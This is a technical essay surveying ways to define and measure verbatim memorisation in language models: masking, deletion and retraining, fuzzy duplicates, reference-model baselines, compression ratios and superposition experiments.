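Masking the verse in the loss keeps it in the model's input but stops training the model to predict it. This affects far fewer tokens than removing every document that contains the verse. If a 50-token verse occurs in one in 10,000 documents and each document has 500 tokens, masking affects 0.001% of the tokens, while removal affects 0.01%. Masking also keeps the rest of each sermon in training, so the comparison isn't confused by the effects of removing that text.

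Rathi and Radford found a similar advantage for medicine. Filtering individual tokens harmed predictions about medicine as much as filtering whole documents did, but harmed predictions about biology less. As an older example of how much a model can learn from short passages, they mention that GPT-2's creators elicited some basic French from it, even though its training documents were in English with occasional snippets of French.

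But a masked string can still influence the model. Reading the verse helps to predict the commentary that follows it, so the model may learn to represent the verse internally even though it is never trained to predict it. Rathi and Radford compared masking with a stricter method that also replaces the unwanted tokens with a blank marker, so that the model never reads them. They then trained both models on medical text and measured how much each needed to catch up with an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the model that had never read the medical tokens needed roughly four times as much text as the masked one, so the masked model had evidently learned something useful from reading them.

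Developers already leave some tokens out of the training loss to discourage recitation. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) introduced this method, called goldfish loss. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), leaving out about 2% of tokens was enough to prevent most recitation. A standard model with 8 billion weights, trained on the test passages 128 times, scored above 0.95 on most of them, where 1 means perfect recitation. Models trained with goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. The score measures the longest sequence of tokens shared by the output and the original, allowing gaps, so a few wrong tokens would hardly lower it. Presumably the models failed to return to the original text after a wrong token. A researcher who masks a string should therefore measure the loss at each token, given the true text before it, because a failed recitation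 may not show how much of the string the model has learned.

Masking also requires finding every copy. The *Apertus* (2025) report, which describes an open language model, chose which tokens to skip in training based on the 50 tokens before each one, so that the same tokens would be skipped in every exact copy of a passage. When copies had different line breaks, training skipped different tokens in each, which weakened the protection against memorisation.

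### Deleting strings and training again

The experiment closest to the forum proposal is in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025). They asked whether a model can complete a text that isn't in its training data, so they first had to define what counts as being in the data.

They used *n*-gram membership, which counts a text as a member of a training set if any run of *n* tokens from the text also occurs in the set. For a text of 50 tokens, *n* = 50 requires an exact copy, while *n* = 5 requires only one shared phrase. In *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, Liu (2025) notes that such definitions are intuitive and widely used, although they can miss paraphrases and translations. Comparing the meanings of passages would catch more, but takes too much computation over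 trillions of tokens.

The team trained models of four sizes, from about 0.3 to 2.8 billion weights, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-weight model did so for 151,598 sequences. The team then deleted these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. In stricter versions, they deleted any 50-token window that shared a shorter run of tokens with one of the sequences.

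| What the team deleted | Share of the training data left | Sequences the new 1.6-billion-weight model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies only | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| Windows sharing 20 tokens in a row | 99.38% | 8.0% |
| Windows sharing 10 tokens in a row | 98.38% | 2.6% |
| Windows sharing 5 tokens in a row | 69.05% | 1.1% |

The new model completed about 60,700 sequences even though every exact copy had been removed. Most of these completions disappeared once the team also deleted windows with a 20-token overlap, which removed only 0.6% of the data. The strictest filter removed almost a third of the data, more than most caps would allow, and part of its effect may come from the model having less text to learn from.

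Larger models did about as well at this as smaller ones. After the strictest filter, the share of sequences completed fell from 1.75% for the smallest model to 0.99% for the largest. But the larger models started with longer lists of sequences, so the number completed rose from about 1,340 to 1,740.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment as one of ten in a single training run of an OLMo 2 model. Their model completed 74.4% of the sequences without having seen them word for word. The rate probably depends heavily on which texts researchers delete.

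### What the retrained models could still complete

After exact deletion, the surviving sequences included famous quotations and many page templates. One sequence was from the Sixth Amendment to the US constitution, on the right to a speedy and public trial. Other pages quoted the amendment with words left out, without a comma or with "wherein" split into two words, so they did not count as exact copies. Another surviving sequence, from a website about surnames, contained questions about where the Irish McSweeney family came from and what its coat of arms looks like. The site repeats these questions for thousands of other families.

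A passage from the constitution also survived the 20-token filter. None of the twenty or so examples the team sampled at each of the two strictest settings is a quotation of this kind. Most continue a visible pattern, such as the alphabet, the ten times table, a week of dates in February, numbered problems from a maths contest or a title repeated several times.

Liu and colleagues conclude that near-copies and simple patterns explain the surviving sequences, and report no sign of "creative generalization". They searched the training data for passages that differed from a surviving sequence by fewer than 20 tokens, and found some for every sequence they checked. But the search took so much computation that they checked only a few sequences, including two at each of the three weaker settings.

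To check whether stricter filters left more patterns, the team used three indirect tests:

- whether GPT-2 XL, an older model of similar size trained on different data, also completed the sequence;
- whether a model trained on other parts of the same web collection completed it;
- whether Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro, given some examples, judged the sequence to be the continuation of a pattern.

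By all three tests, the share of patterns rose as the filter became stricter. The team acknowledges that none of the tests is decisive. The first two can't distinguish a pattern from a text that is common across the web, such as the constitution. Gemini's judgement avoids this problem but depends on what Gemini counts as a pattern. *Apertus* more crudely treats a model's recitation of tables, recipe lists and contents pages as template learning, which typically occurred when no more than 40% of the tokens in the text were distinct.

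One sequence that survived the strictest filter, a list of American presidents, doesn't fit either explanation well. Given George Washington's entry and the start of John Adams's, the model supplied the end of Adams's term, followed by Jefferson and Madison with the correct dates. Nobody could work these out from the prompt, so the model must have learned them from text that the filter kept because it shared no five-token run with the list, perhaps pages that gave the dates in a different format.

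*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* found the same problem when its researchers tried to remove facts. They first deleted sentences in which the parts of a fact appeared together, such as a person and a birthplace. The model still scored 30.1%, compared with 24.4% after they deleted every sentence about the subject.

*Position* (2026), a paper on making models forget chosen data, points out that a model retrained without certain texts should still be able to give the same answers if the information is available in the remaining data. These results therefore don't show that the retrained models had kept the deleted texts. This matters for defining memorisation, because it shows that the model didn't need those exact copies. It also means that deleting the known copies of a text may not be enough to stop a model reciting it. Liu and colleagues also showed that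 fine-tuning on altered copies of a text can teach a model to complete it, even when no copy shares a long n-gram with the original.

### How much an altered copy counts

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured the effect of altered copies, which they call fuzzy duplicates. They generated 100-token passages and tossed a coin to decide whether to add each one, along with several altered copies, to the training data of an existing model. They then measured how well a membership inference test could tell the added passages from the others, and how many exact copies would have made the test work equally well. If ten altered copies have the same effect as six exact ones, each altered copy counts as 0.6 of an exact copy.

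A copy with 10% of its tokens replaced contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, depending on the model. Two such copies therefore contributed more than one exact copy. A copy with half its tokens replaced still contributed 0.13 to 0.19 times as much.

Shared wording mattered more than shared meaning. When the researchers replaced ten tokens with plausible alternatives, the copy counted as 0.65. When they used random tokens, which often turned the passage into nonsense, it still counted as 0.54. Paraphrases written by three other language models counted as only 0.13, 0.21 and 0.34, and those that shared more four-token runs with the original counted for more. Even a copy with 15 random tokens counted for more than any of the paraphrases.

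These models had between one and three billion weights, and the result may not hold for larger ones. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared how different documents would change a model's weights. In less capable models, documents with similar wording led to similar changes. In more capable models, documents with the same meaning increasingly did too, and had almost the same effect as exact duplicates. If this pattern continues, deleting every near-copy of a passage will become less effective as models improve, because they will learn more from translations and paraphrases. The simplest rule that removes the passage's effect will then be longer, so the criterion will place the same passage closer to generalisation.

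Fuzzy duplicates are very common. Shilov and colleagues took 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token web corpus whose makers had already removed near-duplicate documents. From a search of 5% of the corpus, they estimated that each sequence had, on average, about 4,000 further copies with at most 14 token edits and over 20,000 with at most 50. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ only in the name and a few details.

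In the experiments, each copy with up to 14 edits counted as at least 0.6 of an exact copy. If this also holds for very large numbers of copies, deleting the 1,000 exact ones would leave the equivalent of at least 2,400 exact copies. The usual search for shared runs of 50 tokens misses many of the edited copies, because ten changed tokens can split a 100-token passage into eleven short pieces. For each sequence, about 2,500 copies with up to 20 edits would remain after such a search.

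### Applying the removal test to the five strings

A model that recites the opening of Genesis has memorised it, according to this test, because it couldn't do so if every copy were removed. Leaving out only one document gives the opposite result. The rule for deleting copies has to catch misquotations and other translations as well as exact copies, since experience with the US constitution suggests that a model could otherwise still recite the passage. But deleting every text that shares five words with the verse would be too broad, because it would remove other parts of the Bible, such as the passage in Jeremiah that contains "the heaven and the earth".

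The watch spam also counts as memorised, and it is easier to remove because its copies are identical. The test doesn't distinguish the spam from the verse, because the result doesn't depend on whether one person or thousands made the copies.

The private phone number appears in only one document, so removing every copy means removing that document, and a model that outputs the number has memorised it. If the number later spreads to ten websites, outputting it still counts as memorisation, provided the rule for matching copies ignores spaces, hyphens and country codes.

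Under this test, the numbers from 1 to 1000 don't qualify as memorised, because a model can learn to count from other lists. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, models trained on the most strictly filtered data could still count. But the test shows only that a model can produce the list without training on it. A model trained on the list might still use a stored copy instead of counting.

Testing the rental agreement takes two separate removals. A researcher can mask the tenant's name and address on the one page that contains them to see whether the model had memorised those details. Testing the standard clauses requires removing every agreement that contains them. If the model can then no longer complete the clauses, it had memorised the template, even if it had learned nothing from this tenant's copy.

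## Comparing the model with a baseline

The removal test requires a researcher to find every copy of a string and train a new model without them, which is practical only for small models. Researchers can use less compute by keeping the existing model and estimating how predictable the string would be to a model that had not stored it. If the string would be hard for such a model to predict, but the existing model predicts it easily, the existing model has probably memorised it. Measuring that predictability exactly would require a model trained without the string, so researchers use a substitute, and their conclusion often depends on which one they choose.

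### Bits saved beyond a reference model

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, defined memorisation as a saving in description length. Let *H*(*x*) be the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the text *x*. The program can be shorter if it has access to a language model that predicts the text well. If θ<sub>ref</sub> is a reference model and θ is the model under test, the unintended memorisation of *x* is

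$$\text{mem}_U(x)=H(x\mid\theta_{\text{ref}})-H(x\mid\theta_{\text{ref}},\theta)$$

Morris and colleagues measure memorisation as the number of bits the tested model saves, when encoding the text, for someone who already has the reference model. They count the rest of the information the tested model holds about the text as generalisation.

There is no general way to compute the length of the shortest program, so the researchers estimate it from probabilities. A compression method called arithmetic coding can store a text in about −log₂ *p* bits if a model gives the text a probability of *p*. Someone with both models would use whichever gives the shorter code, so the estimate is

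$$\text{mem}_U(x)\approx-\log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x)+\log_2\max\{p(x),\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}$$

Suppose a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 40 with the tested model. The tested model's score is the difference, so it has memorised 160 bits of the passage. If the passage is the opening of Genesis, which the reference model has also learned, the reference might need only 45 bits, and the score drops to 5. The score is zero if the reference needs fewer bits than the tested model.

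The definition also allows for text that a model can work out. Morris and colleagues use the example of 2<sup>100</sup>, which has 31 digits. Encoding 31 random digits would take about 103 bits, but a reference model that can do the multiplication needs almost none to encode these, so a tested model that gives the right answer has memorised almost nothing.

For artificial data, the researchers know the source and can use its true probabilities as the reference. For real text, they use a large model trained on the full data. Its training data includes the tested model's texts, but each text is a smaller part of the whole, so the large model should have stored less about each one. This is reasonable for a text that occurs once. But if a private letter occurs on fifty pages, the reference model may have memorised it too, and the score will be close to zero even if both models can reproduce the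 letter.

### How much a model can hold

The definition is easiest to apply when there is nothing to generalise. Morris and colleagues trained models on strings of random tokens, where each token is equally likely whatever came before. The number of bits in such a dataset is known exactly, and any bit a model saves must come from memorising the dataset. As the dataset grew, the total bits saved rose and then levelled off. The researchers take that level, about 3.6 bits per weight, as the model's capacity. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

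By this estimate, a model with 8 billion weights can hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is less than 0.003 bits per token for a training set of 10 trillion tokens, so the model can't have stored more than a tiny part of the corpus. But the same capacity could hold more than 800 million random ten-digit phone numbers, so a limit on the total is little help in determining whether a model has memorised any particular string.

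The figure of 3.6 bits per weight varies between experiments. Song and Ye (2026) used the same method on very small models in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* and found about 0.785 bits per weight. Their task was modular division, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value. If they wrap around at 7, then 5 divided by 3 is 4, because 3 × 4 = 12, which is 5 more than 7.

Song and Ye's baseline gave every possible answer the same probability, which works for random answers but not for real division. When the numbers wrap around at 113, half of all possible equations is a training set of 6,328, and the answers contain about 43,000 bits. A model that has learned to divide will save nearly all of those bits, and just as many on the half it has never seen, so a score against this baseline doesn't show whether the model learned a rule or stored the answers. They therefore measured capacity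 only on random answers.

They also found that some models learned the rule immediately even though they had more than enough capacity to memorise the training set. The abstract of *How much can language models memorize?*, the retitled 2026 version of the study by Morris and colleagues, describes a different order, in which models memorise until they reach capacity and then begin to generalise.

### When training text is no easier to extract

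Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text, cut into sequences of 64 tokens. The corpus had already been deduplicated, but cutting the documents short turned 1–2% of the sequences into duplicates, presumably because some pages begin the same way. The researchers removed these duplicates too, since even a small share could distort the results.

They then compared how often the models could complete training and test sequences. Models trained on small datasets completed training sequences more often than test sequences. As the datasets grew, the rate for training sequences fell until it matched the test rate. The researchers conclude that with enough deduplicated data, successful extraction comes from generalisation.

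This supports the view that extraction alone is poor evidence of memorisation, but only for the kind of data they used. Removing repeats also removed the verse and the spam, which models reproduce most often. On a real training corpus, training passages can remain much easier to extract than later ones, as Cooper and colleagues found with OLMo 2 32B. A model could also have memorised a few phone numbers even if the average rates are equal.

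### The shortest prompt that produces a text

Another way to measure compression uses no second model. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, look for the shortest prompt that makes a model produce a given text exactly. If *y* is the text and *x*\* the shortest such prompt, the adversarial compression ratio is

$$\text{ACR}(y)=\frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

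where the bars stand for length in tokens. In their experiments, a training text counts as memorised if the ratio is above one. A model that produces a 30-token quotation from a three-token prompt has a ratio of 10, and the researchers argue that the rest of the information must be in its weights.

The prompt can be nonsense. The search for it starts with five random tokens and changes them step by step to make the target text more likely. If the search succeeds, it tries again with one token fewer, and if it fails, with five more. In one example, the chat model Llama 2 produced a quotation about imperfection when two odd tokens followed a request for a famous quote. When told not to give famous quotes, the model refused the ordinary request, but a prompt with about as many odd tokens still produced the quotation. The measure is therefore harder to evade than a recitation test, which a developer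 can defeat with a one-line instruction.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tried the measure on four kinds of text. Pythia-1.4B had memorised almost half of the famous quotations and some of the Wikipedia sentences, but none of the random token strings or the sentences from Associated Press reports published after its training.

The result for random strings was almost guaranteed, whatever the model had learned. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000 times as many ten-token strings as prompts shorter than ten tokens. Each prompt produces only one output under greedy decoding, so at most about one random ten-token string in 50,000 could have a ratio above one.

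The news sentences are a better test, but a similar count of bits makes the result less reassuring. A token chosen freely from 50,000 carries up to 15.6 bits, while a token in a short, standalone sentence of ordinary English carries perhaps 5. A 25-token sentence then has about 125 bits, as much as eight prompt tokens can carry. If the model's outputs were spread over English sentences in proportion to their probability, some eight-token prompt might well produce a sentence the model had never seen, with a ratio of about three. The search may have failed to find such prompts. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that the search gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest prompt, so a better search could change the result for new text.

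Thresholds other than a ratio of one are also possible. The researchers suggest comparing a text's ratio with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks it. They also suggest comparing it with the text's compressed length under a language model that never trained on it, which again requires a reference model.

### The prior-aware ratio

In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, released in February 2026, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh use the tested model, rather than a second one, as the baseline. They test whether a suffix is likely only after its own prefix or after any text. If a model continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", it may just be using a common placeholder name.

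Let *P*(*s* | *p*) be the probability of the suffix *s* after its prefix *p*, and *P*(*s*) its average probability over all prefixes in the training data. The model has memorised the pair if

$$P(s\mid p)>m\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)}>n$$

The first threshold, *m*, excludes suffixes that the model would rarely produce. It is 0.01 for 4-token suffixes and 0.0001 for 50-token suffixes. The second threshold, *n*, excludes suffixes that are likely everywhere. The researchers set it separately for each model by averaging the ratio over stock phrases, such as "I look forward to hearing from you soon", and longer paragraphs in the style of business emails.

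Nobody can average over every prefix, so Tiwari and colleagues use a random sample of 5,000:

$$\hat P(s)=\frac{1}{5000}\sum_{i=1}^{5000}P(s\mid q_i)$$

Here *q*<sub>1</sub> to *q*<sub>5000</sub> are the sampled prefixes. The procedure is repeated five times. The calculation needs only the model's probabilities and a sample of its training data, so it takes far less compute than retraining.

To check the ratio, the researchers compared it with counterfactual memorisation on 50 pairs of prefixes and suffixes from Wikipedia. The suffixes were names, ranging from "United States of America", which occurred about 500 times, to "Starlicide" (a bird poison), which occurred once. For each pair, they trained a small GPT-2 model on text that left out that combination of prefix and suffix but kept the name elsewhere. The logarithm of the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with the counterfactual score,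 so it accounts for about half of the variation in that score. The researchers recommend the ratio for ranking strings, but not as an exact substitute for counterfactual memorisation.

They then applied the test to two families of open models, OPT and Llama. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the strings that passed the first threshold failed the second. The highest figure was for four-token names, many of which belonged to countries, politicians and celebrities. About 40% failed even in a collection of strings chosen because each occurs only once in the Pile. A smaller proportion of strings generally passed both thresholds in larger models, which the researchers attribute to better generalisation from common text and near-duplicates.

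These percentages are less reliable than they look. The ones for long text are probably based on a few dozen strings, since the number of strings with 50-token suffixes that OPT models had memorised stayed between 4 and 29 as the researchers varied *n*. The published scores are also probably on a different scale from the formula. One of the lowest is 3.0, for "Leon Jaworski", the name of a Watergate prosecutor, after a passage ending in "special prosecutor". Under the formula, the passage made the name only three times as likely as random text would. If the name passed the first threshold, the model would then have to produce it after random text at least once in every 300 attempts, which is hardly believable.

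### A famous quotation after a random prefix

The ratio works best for a short name that occurs in many contexts. A long quotation can be just as common and still be very unlikely after a random prefix, because its second half nearly always follows its first half.

Suppose the opening of Genesis occurs in one of every 10,000 documents, each 500 tokens long. Take the first few words as the prefix and the next 50 tokens as the suffix, and suppose the model gives the suffix a probability of 0.9 after the prefix. The suffix starts at about one in 5 million positions in the corpus. If the model gives the suffix almost no probability anywhere else, *P*(*s*) is about 0.00000018 and the ratio is about 5 million. The passage can therefore easily count as memorised, although it is among the most widely quoted in English.

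Estimating *P*(*s*) from a sample of prefixes will usually make the ratio even larger. A sample of 5,000 prefixes has only a 0.1% chance of including one that leads into the passage. Without such a prefix, the sample misses nearly all of the probability that makes up *P*(*s*), so the estimate is too low. Tiwari and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average and that its variance is at most 1/20,000 for a sample of this size. But that bound allows a standard deviation of up to 0.007, about 40,000 times *P*(*s*) in this example.

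The researchers' own examples show the same weakness. The high scorers include passages in other scripts, web links and niche subjects, but also companies' terms and conditions, which they describe as boilerplate that appears verbatim several times on the web. In a second experiment, they trained models on 1,000 sequences, with different mixtures of exact copies and loose near-duplicates of a target. The scores rose with the number of exact copies, up to 60. A string that makes up 6% of a training set is extremely common, yet it received the highest memorisation score under the ratio.

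The ratio measures a suffix's dependence on its prefix more than the string's rarity. The two often go together, since a private detail usually depends on the text around it. But a suffix can also depend on its prefix because of a rule. A model that can count will give the next numbers a high probability after "48,213, 48,214, 48,215" and a very low one after a random page, so the ratio is very large even though the model hasn't memorised the sequence.

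### Reference models for program code

Program code is a hard case for any baseline because two programmers with the same task may independently write the same lines. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) used earlier versions of models as baselines. They prompted versions of OLMo 3 32B from before and after a late stage of training with the beginnings of functions from that stage's data, then compared the completions with the originals.

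In one set of Python functions, the later version of the model produced near-verbatim copies of 1.6% and the earlier version 1.2%. The later version reproduced only 0.5% that the earlier one did not. Without the earlier version for comparison, a researcher might have attributed the full 1.6% to the late stage of training, about three times as many.

The researchers then looked for functions that the model had rewritten. A coding agent ran the original function and the model's version on about ten inputs, and counted them as equivalent if at least 80% of the results matched. Across four models, between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions were equivalent for the later model but not the earlier one, and shared too little wording with the original for a text comparison to find them. One original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The later model reproduced the values in completely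 different code, while the earlier model made up something unrelated.

An earlier version of the model is an imperfect baseline for two reasons. It may have been trained on the same code, which hides memorisation. It may also be worse at programming, so some of the difference comes from the later version's better generalisation. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The earlier version also lacks all the similar functions in the later data. Python functions that the model reproduced in behaviour but not in wording had an average of 83 near-duplicates in meaning, compared with 14 for functions it didn't reproduce. The comparison is therefore closer to removing a whole family of texts than to leaving out one document.

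In *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), Djiré, Barr and colleagues tested for memorisation without using a second model. They made small changes to the inputs of coding tasks and measured the largest drop in performance from one level of change to the next. Such changes should hurt performance more if a model has memorised the answer than if it has learned the skill. They tested eight models on 19 sets of tasks. Scores reached 0.8 for StarCoder on one set of programming problems, but stayed between 0.2 and 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of real software bugs that many researchers suspect has leaked into training data. Scores were below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws.

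The researchers suggest that models may be generalising on these two sets, but there are other possible explanations. A model that does badly from the start has little room to get worse. A model may also have memorised a text so well that a small error in the prompt doesn't matter. High scores are ambiguous too, because they may reflect gaps in a model's knowledge, as Djiré and colleagues note.

Other models can also serve as an informal baseline. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had coding agents write whole programs from a specification and compared the results with the public GitHub repositories behind the tasks. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each had an overlap in 12-token runs above 50% on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks, and above 75% on 8 to 13. Eight other models did not exceed 50% on any task. If the specifications had dictated the wording, those eight should also have shown high overlap, so the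 Claude models had probably memorised some of the code.

### A baseline is a choice of distribution

A reference model is a probability distribution over texts. When we subtract its bits from the tested model's, we treat whatever the reference predicts as ordinary knowledge and count only the rest as memorisation. Choosing a reference therefore means choosing a distribution, which was also a problem with the rarity definition.

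On fresh web pages, no model can use fewer bits on average than the true distribution of the web. If that distribution were the reference, a model that used fewer bits on its training pages would have learned something about those particular pages. With a different reference, such as a model trained only on books, the tested model could also save bits on fresh web pages because it predicts web text better in general, so part of its score would reflect generalisation.

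*TRAP* describes most existing measures as comparisons of this kind. Exposure compares a string with other values that could have taken its place. One score from Carlini and colleagues' study of GPT-2 compares the model's loss on a text with the text's size after ordinary file compression. Other methods compare the model with a general-purpose language model. This baseline accounts for grammar and common knowledge, but not for what a model can learn from its particular task, so a model that has learned the task well may seem to have memorised records it never saw.

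To avoid this, *TRAP* trains the reference on the other half of the same dataset. One experiment used invented job applications, each with a portal number calculated from six details by a hidden rule. The researchers fine-tuned models to give the number, then gave them only the applicant's name and reference code. Without the six details, a model could no longer use the rule to calculate the number, but it could still give the number if it had memorised it. With the easiest rule, models showed almost no memorisation when validation loss was lowest. With rules too hard to learn, they memorised the numbers.

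If a model predicts each of four test strings almost perfectly, the choice of reference gives these verdicts:

| Reference | Opening of Genesis | Watch spam | Numbers from 1 to 1000 | Private phone number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token equally likely | Memorised | Memorised | Memorised | Memorised |
| Model trained on selected books and articles | Not memorised | Memorised | Not memorised | Memorised |
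| Model trained on the other half of the same crawl | Not memorised | Not memorised | Not memorised | Memorised |
| Model trained without any copy of the string | Memorised | Memorised | Not memorised | Memorised |

The phone number gets the same verdict in every row because no reasonable distribution makes those digits likely. The verdicts on the verse and the spam change with the reference, so a score for either means little unless the researcher says what the reference was trained on. The reference in the second row stands in for the text people want modelled, because someone selected its training data.

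### What the baselines imply for the five strings

A model that recites the opening of Genesis has memorised almost none of it by Morris and colleagues' measure if the reference model was also trained on the Bible. The model has probably memorised the passage by the other two measures, because a few tokens should be enough to make the model produce it, as they were for many famous quotations, and the model rarely produces it after a random prefix.

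For the watch spam, the comparison depends on when the reference model's training data was crawled. A reference trained on a crawl from before the spammer started would predict the advertisement poorly, so the tested model would save many bits relative to it. A reference trained on the same crawl as the tested model would predict the advertisement well too. The prior-aware ratio depends on where the suffix begins. A suffix that starts in the middle of the advertisement depends strongly on its prefix, as the verse does. The opening line can follow the text of any page where the spammer pasted it, so the model may give it some probability after almost any text, which makes it more likely to count as common.

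The model needs 31 fewer bits to encode the private phone number than a reference that has never seen it, the same saving as in the comparison of training and held-out loss. The number also passes the prior-aware test if the model assigns it a high enough probability. In the earlier example, where each correct digit had a probability of 0.4, the whole number had a probability of about 0.0001. That is far below the threshold for four-token suffixes and almost exactly at the one for 50-token suffixes, although the ratio would be huge. Prompt compression is a poor test here because a short prompt might produce a number the model had never seen. Three prompt tokens can carry about 47 bits, which is more than enough to specify any ten-digit number.

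The measures differ most clearly on a list of the numbers from 1 to 1000. A reference model that can count predicts the list as well as the tested model does, so the baseline comparison gives a score of zero. The other two measures wrongly suggest that a model that can count has memorised the list. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that a chat model can produce the whole list from a prompt like "count from 1 to 1000", which gives a very high compression ratio. They call such cases a grey area and leave them aside because they are mainly interested in creative works. The prior-aware ratio is also high for most parts of the list, since few random pages lead the model to produce "501, 502, 503".

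For the rental agreement, researchers should again score the tenant's details separately, especially if the reference is larger than the tested model. Suppose the tested model saves 90 bits on the name and address, but the reference does better by 0.2 bits on each of the other 480 tokens. The reference gains 96 bits on these standard clauses, more than it loses on the details, so the whole page scores zero even if the tested model can recite the tenant's address.

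## How repeated strings are stored inside the network

A model that recites the numbers from 1 to 1000 may be counting or using a stored copy, and researchers often can't tell which by testing its output. The two processes should look different inside the network. If researchers could find the mechanism, they might settle the question without choosing a test set, a rule for deleting copies or a reference model.

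### More features than dimensions

At each layer, a network represents its input as a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers who study the inside of networks describe this point as a combination of features, which are properties of the input, such as being in French. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space. A layer with two dimensions can hold only two features if their directions must be at right angles to each other.

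A network can store more features than it has dimensions if each feature is rarely present. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* calls this superposition. Because the features share dimensions, the presence of one also slightly activates others, which is called interference. Interference does little harm when features seldom occur together, and the network can filter out much of it by setting small or negative values to zero.

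Henighan and colleagues thought superposition might explain how a language model recites text. In superposition, memorised sequences share neurons, which they can do without interfering because a model is normally in the middle of only one sequence at a time. The simplest mechanism, a lookup table with one neuron for each memorised sequence, would use up neurons very quickly.

### A network with two hidden dimensions

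To study this, the team trained a tiny network to reproduce its input after reducing it to two numbers. Each input *x* was a list of 10,000 numbers, one per feature. A feature was zero with a probability of 99.9% and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, so an average example had ten active features. The researchers then rescaled every example to length 1. The network computes

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

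where *W* is a matrix of weights, *b* is a list of adjustments and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between the input *x* and the output *x′*. The researchers varied the number of training examples, *T*, and trained on all of them in each of 50,000 updates.

With a small training set, the directions of the 10,000 features were scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors *h* of the training examples formed a regular polygon with *T* corners, so each example had its own direction. With a large training set, the directions of five features formed a pentagon, and the network mostly did not represent the other 9,995.

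To track the change, the team calculated how much of the two-dimensional space each training example had to itself. This quantity, the example's dimensionality, is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat h_i\cdot h_j)^2}$$

Here *h*<sub>i</sub> is the hidden vector of example *i*, and *ĥ*<sub>i</sub> is the same vector scaled to length 1. The denominator adds up how strongly all the examples, including *i* itself, point along *ĥ*<sub>i</sub>. If no other example points along it at all, the dimensionality is 1. In a regular polygon, *T* examples share two dimensions equally, so each has a dimensionality of 2/*T*, or 0.2 for ten examples. The formula also works for features if we use the columns of *W* instead of the hidden vectors.

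With small training sets, the examples had a dimensionality of 2/*T*, as expected, and the features had very little. With large ones, five features had a high dimensionality, though below the 2/5 expected for a pentagon. The researchers think it fell short because the thousands of ignored features each add a little to the denominator.

Test loss was highest between these two regimes, so adding data first made the network worse and then better, a pattern called double descent. The differences were small. Test loss peaked at about 1.01, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs zeros, and reconstructing five of the 10,000 features perfectly would lower the loss only to 0.9995.

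Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same overall pattern. In his version, general features appeared at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and the test loss rose as high as 5,000. Neither he nor the original team could explain the differences. Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student, also found double descent with a tenth as many features and with other loss functions.

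The behaviour between the two regimes was partly a failure of training. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan reported that trying a range of learning rates produced better solutions. A memorising solution had the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, after which general features suddenly became the better solution. Between about 1,000 and 500,000 examples, the memorising solution gradually changed from storing single examples to storing clusters of examples with shared features, so even this simple network could do something between storing one example and learning a general feature.

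### Ten occurrences of a feature, five copies of an example

Jermyn also asked what determines when general features appear. One possibility was weight decay, a penalty on large weights that might become too high if the network stored many examples. Another was that a network can distinguish features only after they have occurred several times in different combinations. Changing the weight decay did not move the transition, but changing how often features occurred did. General features appeared once each feature had occurred about ten times. The pattern was less clear in networks with more hidden dimensions.

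The July update changes what this threshold means. In the original setting, each feature occurs ten times in 10,000 examples and about 500 times in 500,000. Ten is therefore roughly how many occurrences the original training procedure needed to learn general features, not the number at which general features became the best way to fit the training data.

In another experiment, Jermyn repeated a single example in a training set of 30,000. With two or three copies, the network behaved as before. With five copies, it stored the repeated example in a dedicated direction and kept only four of its five general features.

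Each feature occurs about 30 times in a training set of that size, but it is only a small part of each example it occurs in. Every example has a squared length of 1, so the whole set totals 30,000, an average of 3 for each of the 10,000 features. Five copies of one example total 5, while two or three copies total no more than the average feature. This explanation is rough, because some features are more common than average by chance, but it agrees with what Jermyn found.

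A model may store a passage repeated across a text corpus as a special case alongside its general knowledge, and lose some of that knowledge as a result, much as repeated data damaged a general copying skill in a 2022 Anthropic experiment. In a January 2023 exchange, Olah argued that repetition makes part of a large dataset behave like a small one. He also thought that language has an enormous number of very rare features, such as particular restaurants, many of which may occur less than once in 10 million tokens.

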